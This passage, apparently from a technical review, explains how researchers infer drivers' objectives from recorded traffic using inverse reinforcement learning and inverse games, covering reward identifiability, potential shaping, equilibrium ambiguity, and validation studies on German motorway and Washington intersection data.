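A low estimated γ need not mean that a driver is short-sighted. In an open-loop version of the two-half merge, discounting makes each driver's first-half speed change γ times the second-half one, so drivers postpone their effort. The feedback players from earlier also postponed their effort, although they gave the future full weight. Her first speed change was half her second, and his first was three quarters of his second. An open-loop model with their true concerns and discount factors of 0.5 for her and 0.75 for him reproduces their motion exactly. An observer using that model would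 conclude that both drivers were short-sighted, when in fact they were far-sighted and reacting to each other. Armstrong and colleagues' method is open-loop, and they name this as probably the main mismatch between their model and real people.

### Allowing for a range of behaviour

A third way to relax the model is to stop assuming that each driver has one best trajectory. A player with a *mixed strategy* chooses a trajectory at random from a probability distribution. In *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025) first train a neural network to predict the range of trajectories a player would follow if nobody else were around. Each player then minimises the expected cost of conflicts with others plus a penalty for departing from the predicted behaviour.

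If the others' behaviour is fixed, the solution multiplies the usual probability of each trajectory by exp(−expected conflict cost) and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose a driver would normally hold her speed with probability 70% and slow down with probability 30%. If the expected conflict cost is 1.5 for holding speed and 0.5 for slowing, the probabilities become 46% and 54%. The inverse method adjusts a second neural network, which supplies the conflict costs, until the resulting distributions match the recorded motion.

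In a simulated test, five disc-shaped agents crossed a circle, and one of them was a robot using the method. The robot collided in 1% of trials, or 2% with noisy measurements. The rate was 8% when it used only the usual behaviour and 17% when it ignored the others. A comparison method that knew the exact form of the agents' costs and sampled their weights from the right range also collided in 2%. The test used no human data. The method also reveals little about what anyone wants, because preferences about speed or comfort are hidden inside the first network and the conflict costs inside the second.

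### Testing an added parameter on real traffic

In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a game with ten parameters per driver to a larger set of recordings, covering 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C. The game includes a parameter of this kind, a perception delay that makes a driver react to where the other cars were a moment ago. Its median was 1.31 seconds, during which a car travelling at 7 m/s covers about nine metres.

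Adding the delay reduced the average error from 0.93 to 0.88 metres for the 521 vehicles that had another car nearby, a small but statistically significant gain. For new drivers, however, Khakpour and colleagues used the average delay of similar drivers, and the error rose from 7.42 to 7.66 metres when the model was given only the route. They therefore set the delay to zero for prediction.

They attribute this to delay being a personal trait, which an average can't capture. The fitted delays may also have absorbed other errors in the model. For half of the vehicles they checked, changing the delay anywhere between 0 and 3 seconds hardly affected the fit. Even this check overstates how well the data determine the delay, because it held the other nine parameters fixed, and in a real fit they could compensate for a wrong delay.

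An added belief, discount factor or delay is more convincing when it improves predictions of encounters that the researcher didn't use for fitting. A second encounter in which the addition can't affect the driving is an even better check. When driver 1 merges in front of the truck that holds its speed, as in the earlier example, her beliefs about its driver's concerns have no effect, so an observer can infer her own concern of 1 directly. The equation from the first merge then shows that she believes driver 2's concern is also 1. This requires seeing the same driver twice and assuming that she cares as much about the gap both times.

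## Different objectives that produce the same driving

Watching driver 1 merge in front of the truck helped because her beliefs about the other driver no longer affected what she did. Changing the situation can be just as useful when beliefs are not involved.

Suppose a driver wants to travel at d m/s but also dislikes going much faster than the car ahead, which is doing 20 m/s and is still some way off. She chooses the speed v that minimises

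a(v − d)² + b(v − 20)²

Her best speed is a weighted average of the two targets, (a·d + b·20)/(a + b). An observer who measures 27 m/s can conclude only that a/b = 7/(d − 27), so any desired speed d above 27 m/s fits with a suitable ratio a/b.

| Desired speed d (m/s) | Weights a:b | Speed behind a car doing 20 | Speed behind a car doing 10 | Speed on an empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 7:1 | 27 | 25.75 | 28 |
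| 30 | 7:3 | 27 | 24 | 30 |
| 34 | 1:1 | 27 | 22 | 34 |

A thousand more recordings behind cars doing 20 m/s would measure her speed of 27 m/s more precisely but wouldn't rule out any of the rows. One recording behind a car doing 10 m/s could show which row is correct. If she then drives at 24 m/s, a drop of 10 m/s in the other car's speed has lowered hers by 3 m/s, so b makes up 30% of the total weight and her desired speed must be 30 m/s. The other car's speed has to differ enough between the two situations. Behind a car doing 18 m/s, the first two rows give speeds that differ by only 0.35 m/s, which measurement noise could easily hide.

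An objective is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind could single it out. In this example, the objective can be identified from recordings of two situations but not from recordings of only one, however many there are.

### Weights that the data cannot separate

The table gives only the ratio of the weights because, as on the empty road, their overall scale doesn't affect the driving.

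Some features have the same total for every trajectory available to the driver, so their weights don't affect which one she chooses. For example, her dislike of rain doesn't affect how she steers, because steering doesn't change the weather. If an objective contains only such features, every available trajectory is optimal. A fixed penalty per second also has no effect if all the trajectories last equally long, but it favors faster driving if she can finish the trip sooner.

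Other features vary, but they vary together. Suppose every driver in a data set travels at 25 m/s. A gap of 50 metres is then always a time gap of 2 seconds, so a dislike of gaps under 50 metres and a dislike of gaps under 2 seconds explain the recordings equally well. But in traffic at 10 m/s, a driver with the first preference would still keep 50 metres, while a driver with the second would accept 20 metres.

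### Rewards that cancel over a trip

A less obvious ambiguity comes from rewards that cancel out. Suppose a reward function gives a driver 5 points whenever she moves into the left lane and takes 5 away whenever she moves back. On a trip that starts and ends in the right lane, these points add up to zero however often she changes lanes, so they can't influence her driving, even though the reward function seems to describe someone who likes moving left and dislikes moving back.

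The general version starts with a *potential* Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. Here it is 5 in the left lane and 0 in the right. Each step's reward then changes by the potential of the next state minus that of the present one. Over a whole trip, these changes add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a *telescoping sum*. Every potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The first is the same for all alternatives, and so is the last if they all end in the same state. With a discount factor γ, the added term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state, and on an endless trip the discounted last potential goes to zero. Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced this *potential shaping* in 1999 and proved that it never changes which behaviour is optimal.

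Progress along the road works the same way, since the metres gained at each step add up to the distance between start and finish. Wu and colleagues compared each recording with alternative trajectories that all had the same start and goal, so they couldn't have estimated a weight on progress.

### The ambiguity theorems

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which reward functions fit the same behaviour. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an observer who knows the driver's *policy*, meaning the probability of each action in every state. No recording contains that much information, so more data would not remove any ambiguity that remains.

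Their results involve a second transformation, *S′-redistribution*, which applies when an action can have several outcomes. Suppose that when our driver pulls out, the driver behind brakes nine times out of ten and closes the gap the other time. One reward function gives her −1 if he brakes and −11 if he closes the gap. Another gives her −2 either way. The expected reward for pulling out is −2 under both, so they produce the same driving.

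A *maximum causal entropy* driver maximises her expected reward plus a bonus for varying her choices. Two reward functions produce the same policy for her if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same is true of a *Boltzmann-rational* driver, who picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. The allowed differences don't include rescaling the reward, because the theorems treat the degree of randomness as known.

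For optimal behaviour, the set of matching reward functions is much larger. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions in every state if and only if there is a function ψ of the state such that, for every action,

E[R₂ + γ·ψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Here ψ(s) is the total reward that R₂ makes available from state s. The best actions have to achieve it and all others have to fall short, but they can fall short by any amount.

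A perfect driver therefore reveals less than an imperfect one. If she always overtakes the truck, we don't learn whether she would rather follow it at a distance or tailgate it. If she overtakes 80% of the time, follows 15% and tailgates 5%, we learn that she prefers following to tailgating. Skalse and Abate prove that, with maximum-entropy behaviour, every reward function that matches the behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order, provided the environment stays the same. With optimal behaviour, the matching functions have the same best policies but generally rank the rest differently. Imperfect behaviour loses this advantage if the observer has the wrong model of the imperfections.

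These guarantees don't carry over to a new environment. Suppose staying behind the truck is worth −3, so both reward functions in the earlier example favour pulling out. In another town, drivers close the gap half the time. Pulling out is now worth −6 under the first function and still −2 under the second, so only the second still favours pulling out.

A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. With γ = 0.9, the discounted version of the lane rewards gives 4.5 points for moving left, takes away 0.5 for each further step in the left lane, and takes away 5 for moving back. If she moves left and straight back, the total is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. If a planner uses the same rewards with γ = 0.8, the total is 4.5 − 0.8 × 5 = 0.5, so this pointless manoeuvre gives a small net reward. With a potential of 5,000 instead of 5, the net reward is 500, which is enough to outweigh most other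 considerations, and the planner would weave between lanes.

Because potentials can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny change in the discount factor can have this effect. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1 that is tied to how much reward one could lose by optimising the wrong one. After any change in the discount factor, or in the probabilities of outcomes in even one state, some functions that fitted the original behaviour are a distance of 1 apart. (The only exception for the discount factor is an environment where actions make no difference to what happens next.)

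These are worst cases over all conceivable reward functions. A researcher who fits weights to five hand-picked features can't infer a 5,000-point lane reward unless the list contains something like it. Restricting the reward to a few features makes the weights identifiable, but the inferred objective can be no better than the list. In the speed example, two situations were enough only because the formula had two unknowns. The theorems also don't rule out learning from varied situations. As Skalse and Abate report, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining behaviour from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

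### Solution sets for two people steering one car

In a linear-quadratic game, a researcher can describe the full set of objectives that would make the observed feedback rules an equilibrium, because those objectives satisfy linear equations. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues introduced a method for doing this in 2019, and *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (Kumar and Reddy, 2026) extends it to systems in which some quantities have no dynamics of their own.

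The example is a simulated car travelling at 20 m/s, steered jointly by a human driver and an automated system. The sum of their torques determines the steering angle at every instant. Each player's objective has eight unknown entries, six for the car's state and two for the torques, but the observed rules give only two equations per player. This leaves at least six dimensions of ambiguity, only one of which is overall scale. If the steering angle had its own dynamics, there would be a third equation.

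The table shows the weights Kumar and Reddy set for the human and the weights their method recovered. It omits products of different state variables, which the general version also allows.

| Human's feature (squared) | True weight | Recovered, general | Recovered, squares only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from lane centre | 1.0 | 0.106 | 0.308 |
| Heading error | 0.5 | −0.328 | 0.801 |
| Steering angle | 0.1 | −0.621 | −0.991 |
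| Own torque | 2.0 | 0.564 | 0.967 |

Both recovered objectives reproduce the observed control law, though neither is a rescaled version of the true objective. A negative weight on steering angle would mean that the human likes having the wheel turned.

Another problem with the general solution is that its objectives also support a second equilibrium. In the observed equilibrium, both players correct a heading error, the human with 2.0 newton metres of torque per radian and the automated system with 9.5. In the second, the human corrects it with 7.2 while the automated system applies 2.5 in the wrong direction. Solving the forward game with these objectives could therefore produce behaviour that was never observed, even with the same car and road.

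In this example, allowing only squared terms removed the second equilibrium but didn't recover the true weights. Forbidding negative weights would exclude both recovered objectives but leave many others, because the true weights in the table are all positive, and so are the weights of solutions close to them.

### More recordings of the same game

Kumar and Reddy start from a known control law. In practice, an observer has to estimate it from recordings, which adds error. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* analyses how this error affects the inferred weights when the players' objectives can change over time. The method first finds weights that fit the players' control laws at the last time step, then works backwards, using the weights from each step to set up the equations for the previous one.

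The main result is that the error in the weights grows in proportion to the error in the estimated rules. Halving the error takes about four times as many recordings. The guarantee also weakens towards the start of the encounter because the errors accumulate. If the bound on the estimated rules holds with 99% probability at each step, the guarantee for the first of 20 steps holds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

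This bound measures only the distance to the weights that the method would have found if it had known the rules exactly, and those need not be the drivers' true weights. In a numerical test with three players, each step supplied four equations per player for at least ten unknowns. The recovered weights closely reproduced the players' behaviour in 100 randomly generated games, but many other weights would have done so too.

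In a simulation of three cars at an intersection without signals, the average error in the reconstructed states was 0.47 with 20 recordings, 0.10 with 100, and 0.07 with the exact rules. With 20 recordings, the reconstructed paths were visibly off. More recordings of the same game reduce the uncertainty about how the drivers behave, but once their behavior is known, further recordings don't help to choose among the objectives that explain it.

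### Why one equilibrium says little about rewards

Linear-quadratic models fix the form of the costs. Without such a restriction, observing a single equilibrium rules out very few possible objectives. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare. In their numerical version, each gets 3 if both hunt the stag, 1 if both hunt hares, and 0 if they choose differently. The game has two equilibria without randomized choices, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares.

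An observer who sees both hunt the stag learns that neither would gain by being the only one to switch to hares, which gives two inequalities for eight payoffs. The payoffs when both hunt hares could be anything. If they are −1 instead of 1, and the other payoffs are as before, hunting the stag is best whatever the other hunter does, and the hare equilibrium disappears. Freihaut and Ramponi also construct payoffs that fit the observation but create a new equilibrium in which only one hunter goes for the stag. In the real game, the hare hunter would then get 0 but could get 3 by switching to the stag.

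The same thing happens in Sarkar's right-turn example. Suppose the turning driver stops and the oncoming driver speeds up. The observer learns that the turning driver prefers stopping to turning *when the oncoming driver speeds up*, and that the oncoming driver prefers speeding up to slowing down *when the turning driver stops*. An automated vehicle in the oncoming driver's place might need to predict whether the turning driver would turn if it slowed down. That depends on the turning driver's payoffs for turning and for stopping when the oncoming vehicle slows down, and the observation contains no information about either.

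Freihaut and Ramponi propose a stricter definition, which would accept only rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the original game and so keep the strategic situation intact. They acknowledge that it is impractical, because finding even one equilibrium can be intractable. An observer of real traffic would also have to know about equilibria that the drivers never played.

### How randomness helps

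The more practical proposal is *entropy regularisation*, which gives each player a bonus for randomising its choices. Players then choose every action with some positive probability, as in the quantal response model. How often they choose each action shows how much they prefer it to the others, so the observer gets equations for their objectives instead of inequalities.

Suppose the first hunter goes for the stag 78% of the time and the second 89%, and the weights on the randomness bonus are 2 and 1. (The paper prints 0.5 for the first weight, but the frequencies match its inverse.) Let x be the advantage of the stag when the other hunter also goes for it, and y the advantage of a hare when the other goes for a hare. If both hunters have the same payoffs, then

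2·ln(0.78/0.22) = 0.89x − 0.11y

ln(0.89/0.11) = 0.78x − 0.22y

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which matches the true payoffs. The positive value of y also rules out both distorted games. But the observer had to know how randomly each hunter chose and that the hunters had the same payoffs. Even with that knowledge, the equations determine only the differences between payoffs.

Freihaut and Ramponi attribute the improvement to regularisation leaving the game with a single equilibrium. The stag hunt has a single equilibrium only if there is enough randomness. With a regularisation weight of 0.2 for both hunters, there is one equilibrium in which both almost always go for the stag and another in which each goes for it less than 1% of the time. The equations hold at both equilibria, so the inference still works, but anyone who uses the inferred payoffs for prediction still has to decide which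 equilibrium to expect.

In general, the equations determine only an action's average value, given how the other player usually behaves. A driver who pulls out might value it at −1 when the other driver brakes and −11 when he closes the gap, or at −2 in both cases. If he brakes nine times out of ten, both reward functions average −2, so her own driving doesn't reveal which one she has. These are the two reward functions from the S′-redistribution example, with the other driver's choice in place of chance.

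Freihaut and Ramponi show that stronger assumptions can remove this ambiguity. If the game is zero-sum and the reward is the sum of a separate term for each driver's action, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant. Neither assumption suits a merge, because both drivers want to avoid a collision and the value of pulling out depends heavily on whether the other driver brakes.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also studies zero-sum games with entropy regularisation, but writes the payoffs as a weighted sum of known features. If the players have m and n actions, the observed action frequencies give m + n − 2 equations. The weights are unique if and only if there are as many independent equations as features. With three manoeuvres each, there are four equations, so the observer could identify at most four weights, but not nine separate payoffs.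 If features vary together under the observed strategies, some equations are redundant, and Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of weights that fit.

### Estimating the whole set of payoffs

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, study how many observations are needed to estimate the *feasible payoff set*, which contains all payoffs that would make the players' strategies a Nash equilibrium. The set always includes the case where every payoff is zero. Keeping the whole set lets a researcher wait until the application is clear before choosing particular payoffs from it.

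Even the feasible set can be impossible to learn. Suppose one driver never pulls out in a given situation, while another does so once in a million times. In an exact Nash equilibrium, staying must be at least as good as pulling out for the first driver. The second must be indifferent between the two, because a perfectly rational player never chooses a worse option, even rarely. The two feasible sets are therefore very different, although the drivers' recorded behaviour is almost the same. As the rare action becomes rarer, the number of observations needed to tell the drivers apart grows without limit.

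Barbara and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every action a player uses has some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.1%, an observer needs about 3,000 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that rare at least once. Estimating the probabilities accurately takes more observations, and halving the error in the set takes about four times as many. An observer can also learn the set by assuming only that the players are close to an equilibrium, but the closer they are assumed to be, the more observations it takes.

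The second driver is unlikely to be indifferent. If someone pulls out once in a million times, it was probably a mistake. A quantal response model would treat it as one and infer a strong preference for staying.

### When the ambiguity matters

If a vehicle only has to predict how fast our driver will go behind a car doing 20 m/s, it can use any row of the first table. In a game, it must also predict the equilibrium that the drivers play, and the shared-steering example shows that this isn't guaranteed.

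When conditions change, the vehicle can make a prediction from every objective that fits the observed driving. Suppose it has narrowed the driver's desired speed to between 27 and 36 m/s. Behind a car doing 10 m/s, the matching objectives predict speeds from 21.4 to 27 m/s. The vehicle can conclude that she will close in on the slower car, but not exactly when she will reach it. If the whole range leads to the same decision, the vehicle doesn't need to determine which objective is right.

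The ambiguity is harder to avoid when an automated vehicle adopts a driver's objective as its own, such as its owner's. The vehicle may react faster, see further and plan over a longer period than the owner, so even on the owner's usual route it applies the objective under different conditions from those in which the owner drove. It also has to act on one objective instead of a range of possible ones. If it learned only from trips behind cars travelling at 20 m/s, it might drive at 28 m/s or 34 m/s on an empty road when its owner would want 30 m/s.

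## Do the recovered objectives explain real driving?

Several objectives can fit the same driving, but researchers can't assume that any will fit a real person's driving. They may search the whole range of weights and find none that makes a simulated car drive as the person did.

### Judging what a driver does and how she does it

The simplest way to check a driver model is to measure how far its simulated car is from the recorded one. The courtesy and social value studies, Huang and colleagues' study of Highway 101, and the test of foresight in Aachen all used some version of this distance.

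Distance from the recorded position can be misleading as the only measure of a model's accuracy. Suppose our driver overtakes the truck at 120 km/h. One model predicts the same manoeuvre half a second late, which puts the simulated car 17 metres from the recorded position. Another predicts the right timing but has her drift 1.5 metres sideways into the car next to her. Measured by distance, the second model is more than ten times as accurate, although it predicts a crash that never happened.

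Siebinga and colleagues therefore propose a test in two stages. The *tactical* stage checks which manoeuvre the simulated driver performs, such as changing lanes or following the car ahead. The *operational* stage checks how the driver performs it, for example how much room it leaves. Simulated drivers that crash or leave the road in the tactical stage do not go on to the operational stage. How much error is acceptable depends on the automated vehicle that will use the model, because some controllers tolerate prediction errors better than others.

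They recommend recordings from drones or fixed cameras, since people who know they are being watched may drive differently. They also advise choosing recordings by manoeuvre, such as every lane change, because selecting by details such as a minimum speed would remove variety that the model has to handle. Developers had mostly tested such models in other ways. Some let their automated car interact with simulated drivers, whose behaviour nobody had checked against real traffic. Others had volunteers steer a car on a screen, seen from above, with no danger or sensation of motion.

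A convincing test also needs enough drivers whose recordings were not used in the fitting. The number of encounters matters much more than the number of video frames, because errors in successive frames are not independent. If a camera records ten positions a second, a model that is two metres off now will be about two metres off in the next frame. Khakpour and colleagues found a typical correlation of 0.96 between one error and the next. If each error depends only on the one before, the 84 positions in an 8.4-second recording give about as much information about the average error as two independent measurements.

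An error of seven metres is hard to interpret without knowing the error of a simpler model on the same recordings. To test whether one part of a model helps, such as solving a game, researchers should remove only that part, refit the weights and compare the errors.

### 5,581 lane changes on German motorways

Siebinga and colleagues applied their two-stage test to the driver model from *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, which describes one of the first controllers designed to take human reactions into account. They used highD, a collection of drone videos of German motorways. The videos contained 5,581 single lane changes to the left, and the fitting procedure found weights for 3,279 of them.

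They then placed each simulated driver at the start of the scene its weights came from and let it drive for as long as the person had. This should have been an easy test, because the scene was not new and the model was given the surrounding cars' exact future movements instead of having to predict them.

| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% |
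| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in its lane | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

All the real drivers had changed lane, and none had crashed or left the road. If we include the failed fits, the method reproduced the manoeuvre in 1,318 of 5,581 cases, or 24%. The classification is slightly harsh because it counts a simulated driver that changed lane and then hit something only as a collision.

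When the simulated drivers did change lane, they changed later than people did. Their average inverse time to collision as they crossed the lane marking was 0.47 per second, compared with 0.19 for people, which corresponds to times to collision of about 2.1 and 5.3 seconds. Their average time gap was 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 for people. The standardised effect sizes, 0.30 and 0.23, are small by the usual convention, so many simulated lane changes probably looked quite human while others came very late.

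The simulated drivers reproduced car following less well. Human drivers let the gap to the car ahead grow and shrink around a value they seem to prefer, while most of the simulated drivers closed in and tailgated.

An automated vehicle that relied on this model might accelerate just as the driver ahead pulls out of her lane, because the model predicted she would stay in it. It might also drive too cautiously, because the model overestimates how aggressive ordinary drivers are.

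### How fitting a bad feature produces a crash

The model's collision feature is the bell curve described earlier, which depends on the distance between two vehicles but not on their speeds. Suppose the faster car has just passed our driver. She is doing 120 km/h, the truck is 50 metres ahead doing 90, and the faster car is 20 metres ahead in the left lane doing 135. She moves left behind it. This is sensible because the gap to the faster car is growing and the gap to the truck is shrinking.

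The feature implies the opposite, that she has left a safe place for a dangerous one. With distances measured between the vehicles' centres, its value is about 1% of its maximum while she stays behind the truck and rises to 41% once she has moved left. The fitting procedure can adjust only the weights, so it fits her choice by giving collisions a low weight, which makes a careful driver look like someone who hardly minds being close to other cars.

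When the simulated driver starts the same scene with this low weight, moving left still raises its cost a little, so it stays in the right lane. As it approaches the truck, the collision penalty rises, but the weight on it is so low that keeping up speed matters more, and the driver runs into the truck.

Siebinga and colleagues found this pattern when they watched a random selection of the simulated drives. They point out that fitting the weights made the effects of a bad feature worse. With hand-set weights, the same feature would probably have produced lane changes at the wrong moment, but not a driver with so little aversion to collisions.

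They also found cases that no weights could have explained. In one, a driver squeezes into a slow, crowded left lane to get past a truck much further ahead. She is worse off at first and benefits only many seconds later, well beyond the model's 0.2-second horizon.

### Were the features really at fault?

Siebinga and colleagues conclude that the features are the main problem. They acknowledge that each simulated driver learned from a single lane change, but argue that more recordings would only give better weights for the same bad features. They also argue that changing the size or shape of the bell curve wouldn't help, because distance is the wrong quantity. They suggest replacing it with a feature based on time to collision.

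Their account of the collisions is convincing, but they did not refit the model with the new feature, and other choices may have contributed, most obviously the short horizon. Braking as hard as the simulation allowed, at 6.6 m/s², shortens the distance a car covers in 0.2 seconds by only 13 centimetres. That barely changes the value of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 metres, so the simulated driver gains almost nothing from braking within its horizon, while the speed penalty starts at once. A time-to-collision feature would respond as soon as the closing speed fell, so it might prevent crashes partly by making up for the short horizon.

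The horizon could have been longer without making the calculation much bigger. Using only every fifth video frame would have let the same five steps cover a full second. Siebinga and colleagues kept the original frame rate for simplicity and to avoid additional assumptions.

The fitting and the simulation also modeled the vehicles differently. In the fitting, drivers could set their speed directly, but in the simulation they controlled only acceleration. A weight that suits a car whose speed can change instantly may be too low for one that needs time to slow down.

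Some of the collisions may not have been the simulated driver's fault. In the recording, the car behind the real driver might move into the space she leaves when she gets out of its way. If the simulated driver stays where it is, the replayed car can't brake for it, and the test counts a collision.

A separate problem is that the weights could take either sign. This probably explains many of the 2,302 failed fits, as described earlier, but nobody knows how those simulated drivers would have behaved with weights of the right sign.

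The test did not compare the model with a simpler one, and every recording contained a lane change. A crude rule that always changes lane when there is room would have scored well at the tactical stage, although it would be useless for predicting whether a driver will change lane. The results are strong evidence against this model with these features, but much weaker evidence about inferred objectives in general. Siebinga and colleagues themselves argue that a model with different features needs its own validation.

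### Does solving a game improve predictions?

Khakpour and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with the game they had fitted to traffic in Washington, D.C. Their recordings come from four intersections during the evening rush hour. They fitted the game to 819 vehicles in 370 groups and kept another 96 vehicles in 42 groups for testing.

Each driver's cost function covers speed, steering, acceleration, the intended route and the gap to the car ahead. It also penalises predicted closeness to crossing traffic 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds ahead, assuming everyone keeps their current speed and direction. For each trial set of weights, a solver computes an approximate feedback Nash equilibrium, and a search procedure adjusts one driver's weights at a time to bring the simulated paths closer to the recorded ones.

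To isolate the effect of the game, they built two variants with the same cost terms, vehicle dynamics and solver. In the *independent* variant, each driver responds to a fixed forecast of the others. In the *cooperative* variant, all drivers minimise the sum of their costs. They fitted each variant separately, so neither used weights tuned for the game.

They also tested two established models. The maximum-entropy method of Wu and colleagues learned a single set of weights from the same 819 vehicles. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator based on fixed rules, had nine parameters fitted to each vehicle.

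On the recordings used for fitting, the three variants were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 1.00 metres for the game, 1.03 for the independent variant and 1.05 for the cooperative one. Each had ten adjustable parameters per driver and was given each car's final position and arrival time, so all three could be tuned to match the recordings. The fit was even less informative for the one-step merge, because several accounts of the interaction reproduced it exactly.

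The models began to differ when they had to predict drivers who were not in their training data. Khakpour and colleagues assigned each of these drivers the average weights for her type of manoeuvre (such as a left turn with traffic lights). The models were given her route and starting speed, but not how far she would get. The test was run ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the groups each time, so that every vehicle was tested once.

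| Model | All 819 vehicles (m) | 521 with another car nearby (m) | 298 without (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash game | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Maximum entropy | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

Solving a game improved accuracy. Compared with the independent variant, it cut the error by 0.47 metres for vehicles with another car nearby, but by only 0.07 metres for the others. We would expect this difference if drivers adjust to each other. The game also had the lowest error on the 96 held-out vehicles, at 7.42 metres, compared with 7.79 for the independent variant and 7.91 for the cooperative one.

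The improvement is small, though, at about 6% for the interacting vehicles. An error of more than seven metres is large, because the cars averaged only 3.2 m/s and covered roughly 27 metres in a typical recording. About 90% of the squared error lies along the path, so the models mostly got the timing wrong. Some of that error has nothing to do with anyone's objectives, because the data don't include the timing of the traffic lights.

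The game's lead over the maximum-entropy method is larger, but modelling interaction can't be the reason, because the lead was nearly the same for vehicles with another car nearby (0.93 metres) and vehicles without one (0.94 metres). It must come from other differences between the models, such as their features or the use of separate weights for each type of manoeuvre. Separate weights alone improved the game's predictions by 0.13 metres.

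The benefit also disappeared when the models were given each car's final position but not its arrival time. All five models then had average errors between 4.1 and 4.4 metres. The cooperative variant had the lowest error and the independent variant the highest, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Removing all terms involving other cars raised the fitting error from 0.88 to 1.03 metres for the interacting vehicles, but made no significant difference for the held-out vehicles, which were given average weights. The evidence that modelling interaction helps with unfamiliar drivers therefore depends on the comparison between the three variants and should be treated with some caution.

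The independent variant was at a disadvantage in that comparison because its forecast has the other cars driving towards their destinations as if nobody else were there. A car that will have to stop behind another one therefore appears to keep going. A better forecast might have closed part of the gap without a game model. Khakpour and colleagues conclude that drivers are best described as self-interested people who anticipate one another. The data fit that description, but they also fit drivers who simply have realistic expectations about the car in front. Elsewhere the paper more cautiously describes the Nash equilibrium as a way of computing how conflicts resolve, not as a claim that drivers solve games.

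When the solver converged, its plans were usually close to an equilibrium. Khakpour and colleagues tested this by holding the other drivers' plans fixed and searching for a better plan for each driver in turn. In the converged cases, 93 to 94% of drivers could not lower their cost by more than 1%. For plans from the independent variant, only 58 to 60% could not.

An alternative to assuming Nash or full cooperation is to assume a *correlated equilibrium*, in which drivers act on a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring it. The standard example is a traffic light. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) infer payoffs under this assumption in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*. They also model drivers who keep responding to each other's last action, with occasional mistakes. Both ideas seem natural for an intersection, but the traffic in their tests came from the simulator SUMO and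 followed its rules.

### The weight that the recordings could not supply

An objective can predict ordinary traffic reasonably well yet give almost no information about how much drivers mind a near miss. Khakpour and colleagues checked this by varying one weight at a time and solving the game again. The weights on speed, acceleration and reaching the destination clearly affected the fit, but the weight on avoiding crossing traffic did not for 71% of the vehicles they checked.

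The recorded cars didn't come close enough to each other to determine the conflict weight well. Their predicted separation was typically 9 to 13 metres, and at 9 metres the conflict feature is only about 1% of its maximum. The drivers may have kept their distance because they care a great deal about safety, or the traffic lights may have kept them apart, and we can't tell which from the fitted weights. For drivers going straight on, the median conflict weight was 199 at the intersection without lights and 68 at those with lights. However, the weight is too poorly determined, and the vehicles too few, to conclude that drivers were more cautious where there were no lights.

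The conflict weight matters a lot when two cars would reach the crossing point close together. Khakpour and colleagues took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles and shifted one car in time so that both would reach the crossing point within two seconds of each other. In the resulting 93 scenes, both cars planned five seconds ahead and updated their plans every half second. With a conflict weight of 100, which lies between the two medians, 43% of the scenes ended in a collision. Raising the weight to 1,000 reduced this to 12%, and the cars braked more gently because they adjusted earlier. The remaining collisions happened because the penalty for touching another car was capped, so hitting it could carry a smaller penalty than braking. A much stiffer penalty prevented them all.

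Nobody recorded what people would have done in those 93 scenes, but they would surely not have crashed in 43% of them. Siebinga and colleagues' simulated drivers crashed because the feature misrepresented what people had done, whereas the Washington drivers had done nothing that would reveal the weight.

Khakpour and colleagues recommend setting such weights by hand, from targets for safety and comfort. They chose a conflict weight of 1,000 and a steering weight that brought the sideways acceleration in turns close to the recorded values. These changes also slightly reduced the prediction error for new drivers, from 7.45 to 7.29 metres. This is a sensible way to build a simulator, but the part of the objective that prevents crashes then comes from the designer's judgement rather than from drivers' behaviour.

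A car given the average of its group's inferred weights doesn't drive like the average car in that group, because a trajectory doesn't change in proportion to the weights. When the models didn't know how far each car would get, simulated cars with average weights travelled at 3.72 m/s, compared with 3.20 m/s in the recordings, and showed only 81% of the real variation in speed between vehicles. When each car instead received the complete set of weights of one randomly chosen driver from its group, the average speed was 3.00 m/s and the variation was 92% of the real one. Using randomly chosen drivers' weights therefore made the traffic as a whole more realistic, although average weights predicted individual drivers' speed and acceleration more accurately.

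### A new framework without real traffic

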